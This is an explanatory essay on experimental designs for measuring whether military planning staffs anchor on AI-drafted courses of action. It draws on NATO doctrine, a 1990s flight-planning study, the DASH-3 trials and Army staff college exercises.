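# Measuring whether military plans are anchored on AI drafts: experimental designs

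## What anchoring on an AI draft is, and why plan quality does not reveal it

Anchoring on an AI draft is the pull of a language model's first draft on a military plan, beyond what the draft's information and merits justify. It affects the staff, the officers who prepare the plan for a commander. The term comes from the psychology of judgement, where it describes how a number someone has just seen pulls their own estimate towards it, even when the number is irrelevant to the question. Plans are more complex than numbers and have no answer key, so anyone measuring anchoring in a staff has to show the pull without knowing which plan was right.

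### The planning process and where drafts enter it

Richards and Arrington (2026) argue in *The Machine Staff* that military staffs exist because no commander can take in all the intelligence, supply data and reports on friendly forces that a decision needs, so armies divide this information among officers.

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) divides their work into seven steps. Once planning has begun, the staff analyses the mission: what the higher headquarters wants, what limits apply, what the staff has to assume. Then it develops courses of action. A course of action is one candidate way of carrying out the mission, with enough detail to compare it with others. Small teams propose tentative versions and test each one. Do time and resources allow it? Is the likely gain worth the cost? Is it complete, and does it accomplish the mission? Does it differ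 enough from the other candidates? (A staff could meet that last test on paper with two near-copies of the same idea.)

In the analysis step, the staff examines each surviving candidate and, if there is time, wargames it by playing it out against the enemy's most likely and most dangerous responses. The staff then compares the candidates using the commander's criteria and recommends one. The commander can accept it, change it, merge it with another or ask for a new one, and the staff turns the result into a full plan. In an emergency, the commander can tell the staff to develop only one course of action from the start, in which case there is no alternative to compare with a draft that arrives early.

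An AI draft is a course of action or plan that a language model writes and the staff receives before settling on its own. Several sources of such drafts became available or expanded in 2026. In June the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents that scan intelligence and operational systems. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* says the agents turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. The Army Research Laboratory has built COA-GPT, an experimental tool for planning courses of action, and the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* says it was part of a large Army experiment. Headquarters also use general-purpose models. In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, Denzel (2026) says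 he and other planners at U.S. Forces Japan used Anthropic's Claude and other models for drafting and reframing during live campaign planning.

What an AI draft can anchor depends on when in the planning process it arrives. Captains Lajeunesse, Palazini and Tulskie, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, describe how their brigade staff in the 101st Airborne Division used AI during a training rotation at Fort Polk, Louisiana. One tool drafted parts of the mission analysis. Another turned the transcript of a plans officer's twenty-minute spoken walkthrough into a first draft of the operations order in half an hour. But the officers built the courses of action themselves, at the map, with the commander. No AI draft could anchor their scheme of manoeuvre, because they devised it before the AI drafted the order, though the AI-drafted parts of the mission analysis could still have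 shaped how they saw the problem.

### Draft effect and anchoring

The three captains also write that a staff with a structured draft and a deadline "behaves fundamentally differently" from one that faces empty paragraphs. This is the impression of three participants who had no second staff for comparison, but it is plausible. If they are right, the draft affects the staff's behavior, though the effect may not be anchoring.

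The draft effect is any difference in the final plan that the draft caused, and anchoring is the unjustified part of that effect. A staff may keep a draft's idea because the idea is good, or because the draft drew attention to a weak bridge that the officers had overlooked. A commander would want both of those. A staff may also keep an idea because it was already written in neat doctrinal prose and replacing it would have taken an hour, which is anchoring.

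The planning at U.S. Forces Japan shows that AI drafts can affect a plan without any sign of anchoring. The models kept producing tidy explanations of what the command was for, and each broke down in a different place, usually because it put one of the command's roles above the others. After examining where each one failed, the planners recommended none of them and advised the commander to accept three separate roles with separate missions. By Denzel's account, the drafts changed the outcome a good deal, but the outcome resembled none of them. He also says he has seen staffs treat coherent AI recommendations as an acceptable substitute for a decision, which sounds much more like anchoring. However, that observation doesn't show how those staffs would have planned without the recommendations.

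Reports of errors that staffs caught also can't show what share of errors staffs detect, because they leave out the ones nobody noticed. At Fort Polk, the section chiefs found wrong unit designations, inverted phase lines, control measures that did not exist in the original order, and travel times that were off by thirty to sixty minutes. These realistic mistakes are useful to anyone designing an experiment.

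### No right answer to check against

It is hard to test for anchoring by checking whether staffs with AI drafts write worse plans, because "worse" is difficult to define. Armed forces prepare many plans for crises that never come. Even in a real operation, the commander picks one course of action, so nobody learns how the others would have gone.

The plan that goes ahead is tried only once, against what NATO calls "a wilful adversary", and the staff keeps revising it after issuing the order. If the operation fails, the plan may have been bad, but it may also have been a good plan that the enemy guessed, or one that the staff spoiled with changes on the second day. Nobody can run the operation again with the other course of action.

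Wargames can be rerun, but under NATO doctrine their results point to risks and opportunities and "do not validate or invalidate a COA" (course of action). Some of the largest choices in a campaign are about which objectives should take priority when the force cannot reach them all. Denzel argues that more data cannot prove such a judgement correct in advance, because someone in authority has to make it.

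That leaves expert opinion, and competent planners disagree. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (2016) reports an experiment from the early 2000s with CADET, a rule-based program (not a language model) that expanded a sketched course of action into a detailed schedule of who does what and when. Nine Army and Marine officers, all majors or above, graded plans for five brigade attacks without knowing whether a human staff or the program had written them. The experimenters prepared every plan in two styles, so half of the computer's plans had human-looking spelling mistakes and half of the human ones looked machine-made. On a scale of 1 to 10, where 5 meant typical quality in current practice, the computer-aided plans averaged 4.2 and the human ones 4.4. The standard deviation was about 2, ten times the gap between the averages.

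Only part of that spread is disagreement between judges. Each officer graded four plans, which makes 36 gradings for 20 packages, or fewer than two per package, so the figure mixes differences between plans with differences between judges. The written comments are better evidence of disagreement. They show that judges held significantly different opinions of the same product, and that some strongly disliked how much detail the computer's plans contained. Expert ratings can still help judge whether following a draft was a mistake, but a study that relies on them alone will have all this noise in its results.

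Before the grading, a retired officer spent about twenty minutes reviewing and editing each of the computer's plans, and changed or deleted no more than 2–3% of the entries. The officer may have kept the rest because it was sound, which is consistent with the plans getting grades level with those of human staffs. The grades are equally consistent with the officer never thinking of a quite different plan that he or she would have produced alone. The final plan and its grade would be the same in both cases.

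A follow-up at Fort Leavenworth came closer to the question, because its organisers worried that such aids would make plans more by-the-book and easier for an enemy to predict. One team of eight officers planned by hand and another used the aids. The experimenters found that the plans were of comparable quality and saw no evidence of a cookbook approach. But with only one team using each method, the result could reflect who was on the teams as much as the software.

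### What DASH-3 measured

A more recent comparison of quality comes from DASH-3, the third of the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, held in Las Vegas in September 2025. Six companies and one in-house team brought tools that generate courses of action for problems such as planning an air strike, moving aircraft away from a damaged base or protecting a disabled Navy vessel. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives the Air Force's results. People typically took around 19 minutes to generate courses of action, and 48% of these counted as viable and tactically valid, meaning roughly that they could work with the fuel, forces and time available. The tools took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's courses of action met that standard.

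Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the programme behind the experiment, qualified the comparison in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The company whose tool scored 97% had first normalised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and converted the narrative documents into a form its software could read. The human participants, from the US, Canada and the UK, were working outside their normal training and on unfamiliar data. They had about twenty pages of briefing documents to remember and were deliberately put under stress. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training. The comparison also sets the best of several tools, at 97%, against the humans as a group, at 48%.

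Even if the figures held everywhere, they would compare people with machines, while anchoring concerns people working from a machine's draft. A staff that copied the best tool's output without reading it would score 97%, about twice the score of the officers who planned without AI. A staff that examined every draft and repaired each unviable one would score 100%. A study would need hundreds of plans to detect that three-point difference. When drafts are usually better than what the staff would have written, anchoring raises the quality score.

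A viability rating also doesn't measure how predictable a plan is, which matters in war. Under NATO doctrine, staffs should look for the least predictable courses of action that are still feasible. If many staffs kept the choices that the same AI tool usually makes, each plan could be viable and an opponent with a similar tool could still guess much of it.

The DASH-3 participants worked with the tools as well as against them. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who was sceptical at the start, told Henley that the AI gave the operators "a solid starting point" and that some outputs were "about 80% solutions". For the study of anchoring, the important questions are what the operators did about the other 20% and whether they would have arrived at the 80% without help. Henley's account has no figures on either. Other public evidence is sparse. Park, Shim and Kim (2026) note in *Architecture of an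 AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* that security rules and commercial secrecy limit published evaluations of complete systems of this kind.

### The no-draft baseline

The standard way to answer the question about the 80% is to look at what staffs produce when they never saw the draft. The no-draft baseline is how often these staffs produce the same content as the draft, or how closely they match it.

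In an invented example, an AI draft sends the main attack across a river at the northern ford, and 16 of the 20 staffs that received it do the same in their final plans. This 80% agreement doesn't show how strongly the draft influenced them, because some might have chosen that ford anyway. If 14 of 20 comparable staffs planning the same mission without a draft also choose the northern ford, most of the agreement comes from the terrain and the mission. The estimated draft effect is then 10 percentage points, a difference that chance could easily produce in groups this small. If only 4 of the staffs without a draft choose it, the estimate is 60 points.

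Even the 60 points need not all be anchoring. Write D for the share of staffs with the draft that choose the northern ford, and B for the share without it. Write M for the share that would choose it if every staff took in the draft's information and then judged its ideas strictly on their merits. Then:

D − B = (M − B) + (D − M)

The left side is the draft effect. On the right, M − B is the justified part and D − M is anchoring. If the draft revealed that the southern crossing cannot bear tanks, M might be 75%, which leaves 5 points of anchoring. If the draft gave no good reason to prefer the northern ford, M stays at 20% and all 60 points are anchoring. D and B can be estimated in an experiment, but M cannot be observed. Experimenters can get around this by putting content of known merit into the draft.

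Two of the four kinds of measurement do this. A planted flaw is a known mistake that the experimenter puts into the draft to see whether the staff removes it. An arbitrary feature is a choice no better than a stated alternative, which the experimenter sets at random to see whether final plans follow it. Similarity scoring compares whole plans with the draft to measure how much closer staffs who had the draft come to it than staffs who did not. The fourth measure counts the alternatives a staff considered, meaning distinct courses of action that it developed, evaluated and could have chosen, because a draft may narrow the search long before the commander decides.

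## An early experiment: thirty pilots and a computer's suggested route

An experiment with airline pilots in the early 1990s used early forms of nearly all these measures. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, studied how people's search for alternatives changes when a computer suggests a plan. Thirty pilots each replanned four flights around storms, with different amounts of help from the computer. *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a longer NASA report on the same experiment by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, has fuller tables.

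### Three versions of one planning tool

Each pilot worked alone at a computer with two screens. One showed a map of the United States with the aircraft's route, the current weather and a forecast for an hour ahead. The other gave altitudes, turbulence, arrival time and remaining fuel, and let the pilot compare up to four routes.

In the sketch-only version, the pilot drew a route by clicking on navigation points in sequence, and the program worked out altitudes, fuel and arrival time. The on-request version added a route finder. The pilot set the most turbulence and precipitation he would accept, and the program found the shortest route within those limits. The automatic version had both tools and also displayed, at the start of each case, a computed route that allowed no turbulence or precipitation. The experimenters told the pilots in this group what the limits were, and that they could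 accept the route, keep the original one or develop their own.

The sketch-only group is the no-draft baseline, and the route shown at the start stands in for the AI draft. The experimenters randomly assigned ten pilots to each version. The pilots were all men, came from eight major airlines, and averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each session took three hours, about half of it training, and the pilots thought aloud as they worked.

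### The poor suggestion in Case 3

The third flight ran from Cheyenne to San Antonio through scattered thunderstorms, some too tall for the aircraft to fly over. The program automatically suggested going east, through a gap between two large, severe storms that could easily grow together. It chose this route because it treated the forecast as certain, and the forecast showed the gap staying open. The experimenters picked the case because of this weakness, built it on real weather data, and predicted that some pilots in the automatic group would follow the suggestion. A better route ran to the west, and the program would suggest it if a pilot allowed light turbulence and light precipitation.

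One of the ten sketch-only pilots chose the eastern route, compared with three in the on-request group and four in the automatic group. The estimated draft effect of the automatic suggestion is therefore 30 percentage points, although a difference of three pilots could well be chance. If the effect is real, it is hard to justify any of it on the merits, because all three versions gave access to the same weather data and the suggestion added no new reason to go east. In the debriefing, at least two of the eight pilots who chose the eastern route agreed that it was worse and said they would rather have gone west.

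The on-request figure is harder to interpret because the program's suggestion depended on what the pilot asked for. One pilot in that group allowed light turbulence and precipitation, received the western route and took it. The figure of three out of ten therefore reflects both how many pilots received the poor suggestion and how many of them followed it.

Another problem is that all the pilots saw the cases in the same order. By the third flight, the automatic group had already received two sound suggestions, which may have raised their trust in the program. This is realistic, since many staffs will also have seen good drafts before a bad one arrives, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of the third suggestion itself from the effect of the program's good record.

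Avoiding the eastern gap didn't guarantee a good plan. One sketch-only pilot went all the way around the eastern side of the storms and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed. Two others in that group each made six attempts before settling on a route.

### How pilots rejected the better route

The think-aloud records show how some of the automatic group came to choose the eastern route. Several of them looked at the suggestion, then produced a western route for comparison, either by sketching it or by changing the limits. They opened the turbulence display, saw moderate turbulence at some altitudes in the last third of the flight, and rejected the western route for that reason alone. Having no other candidate, they went back to the suggestion. None showed signs of considering what would happen in the eastern gap if the forecast was wrong.

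One pilot in this group compared the suggested route with the original before looking at any weather. He then sketched a western route but rejected it because turbulence was forecast up to 29,000 feet, although the aircraft could fly at 33,000. A pilot in the on-request group, who had also received the eastern suggestion, found moderate turbulence late on his own western route too, but he raised the altitude of that leg and eventually flew west. The eastern route had a more serious danger, which the pilots who took it did not examine.

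The same kind of reasoning could lead a pilot east without any suggestion from the computer. The one sketch-only pilot who chose the eastern route built it a leg at a time, asking at each navigation point which next point was farther from the nearest storm. Layton and colleagues call this elimination by aspects, the psychologist Amos Tversky's term for discarding options on one criterion at a time. The pilot also looked at the forecast when he should have looked at the current weather, which showed no storms south of Pueblo, where a western route would have started. If he had been in the automatic group, his choice would have looked like a clear case of the computer leading a pilot astray.

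### The group that explored most accepted the poor route most

The experimenters also counted how many pilots in each group examined more than one class of route in detail. In the first case, for example, routes north of the storm formed one class and routes south of it another. A route counted as examined in detail if an actual flight plan for it was on the screen. The table shows these counts beside the pilots' final choices. For Cases 1 and 3 the choice is the computer's route itself, and for Cases 2 and 4 it is any route on the same side of the storm as the computer's.

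| Case | Final choice matched the suggestion, of 10 (sketch-only / on-request / automatic) | Examined more than one class of route, of 10 (sketch-only / on-request / automatic) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 / 9 / 9 | 4 / 0 / 0 |
| 2 | 6 / 9 / 10 | 8 / 5 / 4 |
| 3 | 1 / 3 / 4 | 5 / 3 / 9 |
| 4 | 5 / 5 / 7 | 6 / 5 / 9 |

Case 1 fits the expectation that a suggested route makes pilots search less. Four sketch-only pilots examined routes on both sides of the storm, and nobody with access to computed routes did. The pattern reversed in Case 3, where nine of the ten automatic pilots examined more than one class of route, compared with five sketch-only pilots and three on-request pilots. The automatic group still accepted the poor route most often.

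Part of the reversal probably comes from how classes were counted. In Case 1, all ten automatic pilots were counted as having examined one class, even those who had drawn nothing, so the count seems to have included the computer's route. If so, an automatic pilot needed to produce only one route of his own to reach two classes, while a sketch-only pilot had to draw both. Even so, nine pilots looked at something other than the suggestion, and at least three of them must have chosen the eastern route anyway, so counting alternatives would not have revealed the problem in their planning.

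### Where the suggestions helped, and where nobody could say

Case 2 is the best argument for giving planners a suggestion. On a flight from Oakland to Joliet, near Chicago, a line of thunderstorms blocked the way. The southern storm looked smaller on the map, but the winds were headwinds to the south and tailwinds to the north. Four of the ten sketch-only pilots went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Only one of the twenty pilots with access to computed routes went south.

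Layton and colleagues attribute part of the difference to three sketch-only pilots who never opened the wind display. Exploring both sides did not guarantee the better choice here either. Eight of the ten pilots had drawn routes on both sides, so at least two of the four who went south had also seen the better side.

The on-request group checked the winds even less. Only three of its ten pilots opened the display, but nine went north. The program's fuel and time figures already allowed for wind, so these pilots had some basis for their choice. But they relied on the program to account for the winds, much as the pilots in Case 3 relied on it to account for the storms. Relying on the program saved fuel here, but in Case 3 it led pilots towards dangerous weather.

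The program's route had its largest effect on pilots' final choices in Case 1, though it made little difference to the quality of their plans. All thirty pilots, flying from Portland towards Chicago, went north of the storm. In each group with computed routes, nine of ten pilots chose the program's route, compared with two of ten in the sketch-only group, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p < 0.004). The draft effect, measured against that sketch-only baseline, was therefore 70 percentage points. Six sketch-only pilots stayed farther north, leaving more room in case the storm moved. Layton and colleagues consider all these routes reasonable, so experts grading the plans might not have detected the effect. It is unclear how much of the effect was anchoring, because the program's route also saved fuel and a pilot could have had good reason to prefer it.

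In Case 4, from Albuquerque to New Orleans, the computer suggested passing north of an isolated storm near Dallas. The southern route took three minutes longer and used about 2% more fuel, but the storm was drifting north-east, and ten of the thirty pilots thought the extra safety was worth it. Seven pilots in the automatic group went north, compared with five in each of the other groups, which is weak evidence of any effect. Layton and colleagues say there is no objective way to decide which pilots were right.

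### The objection to "overreliance"

Layton and colleagues object that "overreliance" and "overtrust" are "rather shallow labels" for the automatic group's behavior. Pilots who produced a rival route and compared it with the suggestion before going back to it were not accepting it blindly. The choices in the table support this view. Nine pilots in the automatic group accepted the sound suggestion in the first case and ten did in the second, but only four accepted the poor one in the third.

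Their second objection is that the label doesn't explain what happened, and they offer a mechanism. In Case 1, a sketch-only pilot had to decide at one navigation point whether to turn south or keep going east. He zoomed in to choose, saw that the southward leg passed close to the forecast storm, and wondered what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Eighteen of the twenty other pilots looked at the finished route on the national map, where it seemed fine. On this account, drawing the route made pilots consider uncertainty, which those given a finished route never had to do.

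The experimenters worked this out afterwards. They had predicted in general terms that pilots with automatic suggestions would think less about uncertainty, but they had not foreseen that it would matter in Case 1. They admit that, like the pilots, they had failed to think through how the weather might change. Their explanation is plausible and agrees with what the pilots said aloud, but nobody tested it separately. Unlike the automatic group, the sketch-only pilots had no suggestion and had to build every route leg by leg. Either difference could have produced the results.

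The remedy depends on the explanation. Layton and colleagues recommend changing what pilots see instead of warning them, which is the obvious response if pilots simply trust the machine too much. For example, the computer could show its best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot has to look at the weather to choose between them. The researchers add that pilots might then fixate on those routes and miss a better one that the computer didn't show.

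None of this rules out anchoring in the automatic group. A planner can examine alternatives seriously and still judge the draft less strictly than the alternatives, which would pull the final plan towards the draft even without blind trust. The authors conclude that the pilots who received suggestions in Cases 1 and 3 reasoned less about the uncertainty of the forecast, or not at all.

### The repeat with dispatchers

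Airline dispatchers plan and monitor flights from the ground, so their work is a little closer to a staff officer's. Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993), in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, describe an identical experiment with 27 dispatchers. Smith et al. (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, discuss the dispatchers and the thirty pilots together. They conclude that a suggestion early in a person's own evaluation of a problem can change how that person assesses the situation and weighs the alternatives, and that a poor suggestion can strongly influence the person towards a poor decision. Their summary of the results does not separate the two groups and gives no counts, so it does not show how large the effect was among dispatchers.

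The pilots' choices are weaker evidence that an early suggestion does more harm than a later one. In every case, the on-request and automatic groups differed by no more than two pilots. Pilots in the on-request group could ask for a route almost immediately, so the two versions may not have differed much in timing. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang et al., 2024) later compared AI recommendations with support that continues throughout the decision, in a study of 32 professional pilots dealing with diversions.

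### From a flight route to a staff plan

A staff's task differs from the pilots' in ways that could make anchoring either stronger or weaker. The pilots worked alone. In a staff, an intelligence officer may object to something the operations officer has accepted, but each may also assume the other has checked it. The pilots had about ninety minutes for all four cases. A staff may have days, which gives it more time to find a flaw but also more time to build its plan on that flaw.

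The program was also much simpler than a language model. It searched for the shortest route within fixed limits and showed it as a coloured line on a map, with the limits stated. An AI draft gives an officer pages of fluent prose, perhaps with reasons for each choice, but it may omit the assumption that makes the plan dangerous.

Routes are also easy to compare, because a map shows whether a pilot went east or west and whether he had drawn the other route first. A course of action is harder to compare because it combines many connected choices about forces, timing and terrain, and a staff can change half of them while keeping the draft's central idea.

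## Choosing which staffs to compare

The flight-planning experiment could separate the effect of a suggested route from the effect of the weather because one group of pilots never saw a suggestion. A study of staffs also depends on the choice of groups to compare. Each condition to which the experimenter assigns staffs is called an arm, and a difference in results between two arms reflects everything that differs in their conditions, intended or not.

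### What each comparison isolates

The basic comparison is between staffs that receive an AI draft and staffs that receive none. It estimates the draft's total effect, so it can't separate anchoring from the benefit of the draft's useful content.

The experimenter should write the draft before the study begins and score every plan against it, including the plans of staffs that never see it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, call this silent deployment, in which the system makes and stores a recommendation for every case, even when the person deciding doesn't see it. Every staff in the AI arm should also get the same finished draft. If each staff prompts the model itself, each will work from a different draft, and the staffs that are better at prompting will probably get better ones.

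Both arms need the same time and, apart from the draft, the same documents. If the draft contains a fact that the other documents lack, such as the load limit of a bridge, the experimenter can give that fact to everyone in a note so that it can't explain a difference between the arms. The draft may still contain a good idea that the staff wouldn't have had alone, so part of its effect may be justified.

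Some officers may follow a draft because a machine wrote it, and others may distrust it for the same reason. To measure this effect, the experimenter gives two arms the same draft and tells one that a language model wrote it and the other that an officer did. The officer needs a plausible rank, because a draft from the commander's chief planner will carry more weight than one from an unknown captain. The experimenter should also ask each staff afterwards who they thought wrote it, since many officers now recognise AI prose.

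Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran a small-scale version with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Each cadet classified ten aircraft as friendly or enemy, with seven or ten seconds for each, then received advice from either "an AI" or "a human analyst" and could change the answer. Cadets reportedly switched 6.5% of the time after AI advice and 6.1% after human advice, which is no real difference. Whether the adviser had been extensively tested made more difference (8.5% against 4.6%). These levels are doubtful because the paper also gives an overall switching rate of 14%, and an average can't be higher than both of its parts. The rates for AI and human advice may be shares of all trials with advice, rather than of the trials with each type of adviser, in which case the true rates are about double and still nearly equal.

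The advice may have influenced the cadets equally under both labels, so equal rates don't show that it had no influence. The cadets also worked alone on a yes-or-no question for a few seconds, which is very different from a staff arguing over a plan for two days.

A study can test the broader question of whether AI drafts affect plans differently from other drafts by adding an arm whose staffs receive a draft that a human planner actually wrote. Staffs have always inherited drafts, such as last year's plan or a concept from higher headquarters. If the human-written draft moves final plans as far from the no-draft baseline as the AI draft does, the likely cause is having any draft. If the AI draft moves them further, the cause could be its content, fluency or label, since all three differ between the drafts. The two drafts will probably recommend different things, so each needs its own no-draft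 baseline.

Two arms can instead receive AI drafts that are identical except for one choice, such as whether to cross at the northern or southern ford. Any difference in where the staffs cross then comes from the content of the draft, and the comparison doesn't need a no-draft arm.

### Early and late drafts

An experiment can also vary when staffs receive the AI draft. One arm gets the draft with the mission, before any planning. The other arm plans first, submits its plan, then receives the draft and may revise. Comparing the two arms' final plans shows the effect of receiving the draft early. The second arm also lets the experimenter compare each staff's plans from before and after it saw the draft. If a staff attacks across the southern ford in its first plan and the northern ford in its second, the change can't be due to having different officers.

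A staff that changes its plan after reading the draft might just have had second thoughts. To measure this, some staffs should hand in a first plan, receive no draft, and get as much time to revise as the others. Suppose 3 of 10 staffs switch to the northern ford after reading the draft, and 2 of 10 switch after only rereading their own plan. The draft then accounts for about one of the three switches. The West Point experiment didn't let cadets revise their answers when they received no advice, so nobody knows how often they would have changed their minds anyway.

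Recording the first plan also has a drawback, because officers who have just handed in a plan may defend it. Kahn and colleagues note a similar ambiguity in their own results, since a cadet who ignored the advice may have distrusted it or simply been confident in the first answer. A late-draft arm therefore measures how far a draft can move a staff that already has a plan, which probably underestimates its effect on a staff without one. The arm is still realistic, since the brigade staff at Fort Polk worked in roughly this order.

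### Random assignment

All of this assumes that the staffs in the different arms were alike at the start. The experimenter can make them alike on average by forming the staffs first and then randomly assigning each one to an arm. If staffs could volunteer for the AI arm, it would fill with enthusiasts, who might follow drafts more readily than other officers or might have used the tools long enough to know where the errors usually are.

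Random assignment has to apply to whole staffs, because the members produce one plan together. A staff of sixteen officers therefore counts as one result. Giving the draft to half the members doesn't create two arms, since they will talk about it with the other half. Wang and Baiocchi assume in their method that the help one decision-maker receives doesn't affect another's decisions. At a staff college this has to be enforced, because neighbouring staffs also talk to each other. The simplest way is to have all the staffs plan on the same days in separate rooms, with instructions not to discuss the exercise until it ends.

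A staff that receives the AI draft but never opens it should stay in the AI arm for the analysis. If the experimenter removed such staffs, the AI arm would contain only staffs inclined to use a draft, while the no-draft arm would still include some that would have ignored one.

### An example with 24 staffs

Suppose a staff college has 24 staffs and randomly assigns eight to each of three groups. All of them plan the same river crossing. The first group receives no draft. The second receives an AI draft, labeled as such, that proposes attacking across the northern ford. The third receives the same text with a major's name on it. In these invented results, two staffs without a draft choose the northern ford, compared with six that saw the AI label and five that saw the major's name.

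| Comparison | Staffs choosing the northern ford | Difference | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI label against no draft | 6 of 8 against 2 of 8 | 50 points | The total draft effect |
| Major's name against no draft | 5 of 8 against 2 of 8 | 37.5 points | The effect of the same text when the staff thinks an officer wrote it |
| AI label against major's name | 6 of 8 against 5 of 8 | 12.5 points | The effect of the source |

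The last difference is the first minus the second. If these estimates are right, three-quarters of the draft effect would have occurred even if the draft had carried a human name. Warning officers specifically about AI would then address the smaller part of the problem, and a commander might do better to withhold all drafts until the staff had developed its own ideas.

But with eight staffs in each group, a 12.5-point difference is only one staff. Even the 50-point difference is weak evidence, because if the draft had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 13% of the time. No row measures anchoring alone, either, because some staffs may have followed the draft for good reasons.

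The college could use its third arm for a draft that a major really wrote. It would then learn whether AI drafts anchor staffs more strongly than human drafts do, but the comparison in the last row would mix the effect of the draft's source with the effect of its different content.

### Crossover designs and carry-over

Few colleges can supply 24 staffs, so crossover designs are appealing. Each staff plans two scenarios, one with an AI draft and one without, and serves as its own comparison. This removes much of the noise from differences in staff ability and yields two plans per staff. Half the staffs get the draft first and half get it second. Each scenario appears equally often with and without a draft, so an easier scenario can't favour one condition.

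The weakness of testing each staff both with and without a draft is carry-over, which means that the first condition affects what the staff does in the second. Suppose the AI drafts for both scenarios keep a third of the force in reserve. In the first scenario, 70% of the staffs with a draft do the same, compared with 30% of those without one, a difference of 40 percentage points. The groups then swap conditions for the second scenario. Again, 70% of the staffs with a draft keep the large reserve, but so do 45% of those without one, because some picked up the habit from their earlier draft. The second difference is only 25 points, and the average over both scenarios is 32.5, which understates the true effect of 40 points.

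Wang and Baiocchi have names for the parts of this sum. The immediate effect is the difference that help makes to someone who has never had it before, 40 points here. The skilling effect is the difference that past help makes once it is gone, 15 points here. (The name comes from the worry that people who rely on algorithms lose their skills, but the arithmetic works for any outcome.) So:

second-scenario difference = immediate effect − skilling effect = 40 − 15 = 25

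Carry-over can also exaggerate the result, because a staff that found an embarrassing mistake in its first draft might avoid anything resembling that draft in the next scenario. A week's break would deal with tiredness, but officers would still remember how the draft was organised and whether it was reliable.

Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithm assistance, more than half of them in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with the way people's behaviour changes over repeated use. Their own design extends the ordinary crossover by adding people who always have help and people who never do. With two scenarios, that makes four groups of staffs: draft both times, draft then none, none then draft, and no draft at all. The extra groups make it possible to measure the habituation effect, the difference between having had help all along and getting it for the first time.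 An ordinary crossover can't measure this because no staff has a draft twice. Wang and Baiocchi developed the method for fixed algorithms that recommend a single decision. They place language models outside its formal scope, though they think the same concepts apply.

Four groups need more staffs than two, and Wang and Baiocchi suggest a plain two-arm trial when decision-makers are scarce. A college that still wants a crossover can announce beforehand that the first scenario will provide the main result. No staff will have worked with the drafts before then, so carryover between scenarios can't bias that comparison. However, if the college wants to know how staffs plan after six months of working with AI drafts, habituation is part of the effect it needs to measure, and a first encounter would miss it.

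### Military trials so far

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have randomly assigned whole military staffs to plan with and without an AI draft. The closest thing to a direct report of anchoring is Wilcox and Metcalf's (2026) account, in *AI Command and Staff*, of a wargame at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025. Early in the game, a team asked Donovan, an AI system running GPT-4o on a classified network, for a solution. Its plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players noticed this thirty minutes into play, and even then one of them said, "The machine said it was okay."

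Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that the recommendation anchored the team, though they acknowledge that their evidence is anecdotal. The remark does sound like deference to the AI, but planners working without AI also overlook resource limits. Without a no-draft arm, we can't tell how long they would have taken to notice this one.

Another exercise they describe shows how easily a missing baseline could mislead. Army strategists were developing a US response to a Chinese cyber-attack, and neither they nor the AI tool brought up Taiwan. The lead facilitator had noticed student proposals leaving Taiwan out ever since it faded from the news, so this group might well have omitted it without the tool. An observer who didn't know that might have blamed the tool for narrowing the discussion.

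The Marine Corps Command and Staff College ran a longer trial but did not compare plans. In four of its five planning exercises in 2024–25, a few students had access to a language-model tool. Drawing on surveys and the vendor's usage records, Chapa and Cantu (2025) report in *Human-Machine Planning* that students used the tool most during mission analysis and less in later steps. Students who used it in the later steps rated its answers more highly, which Chapa and Cantu suggest may be because a self-selected group had persisted with it.

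These records help show where anchoring might begin. If officers mostly consult the model during mission analysis, it may shape their view of the problem before any course of action exists. Students also used it more when working outside their own specialty, where they are presumably less able to spot its errors. One artillery officer, for example, was much keener to use it when playing a sustainment or information planner. But usage logs don't show what the staff did with the model's answers.

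The trial also shows why an experimenter should hand out a draft instead of access to a tool. The students often preferred to ask each other, and many struggled to get anything useful from the model. A study that randomly assigned access under those conditions might find almost no average effect because few people used the tool, even if the tool's drafts strongly influenced those who did.

An experiment at the US Army Command and General Staff College at Fort Leavenworth came closer to having separate arms. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), by an instructor and a student, describes how fourteen students did mission analysis by standard methods while two others built AI agents to produce the same briefing. The pair finished in two hours and the larger group in about five. The experimenters rated the AI briefing 60% equivalent to the human one, or 90% without the slides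 that relied on maps and graphics. Like DASH-3, this compared two ways of producing a document. The fourteen students had no AI draft to follow, so the experiment could not show anchoring.

The equivalence score gives some indication of the no-draft baseline for mission analysis, but it is too rough to use in another study. It comes from one staff, and the only defined point on its scale is 100%, which means an exact match.

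Several staffs worked in parallel in the college's wargame of 12 November 2025. According to Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*, two groups of sixteen officers used an AI agent to work out the result of each turn, while other groups used manual methods. The AI groups completed nine turns between them, and no manual group completed more than two. The AI groups also identified 40% more risks and branches (alternative ways the operation might develop), but they had more turns in which to find them.

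These officers had spent three days developing their courses of action before the AI agent judged them, so the exercise resembled a late-draft arm. The college could have compared the plans from before and after the wargame, in both kinds of group, to see how much the AI's judgements changed them. The published results are counts of turns and risks, and nothing in the account suggests that the groups were randomized.

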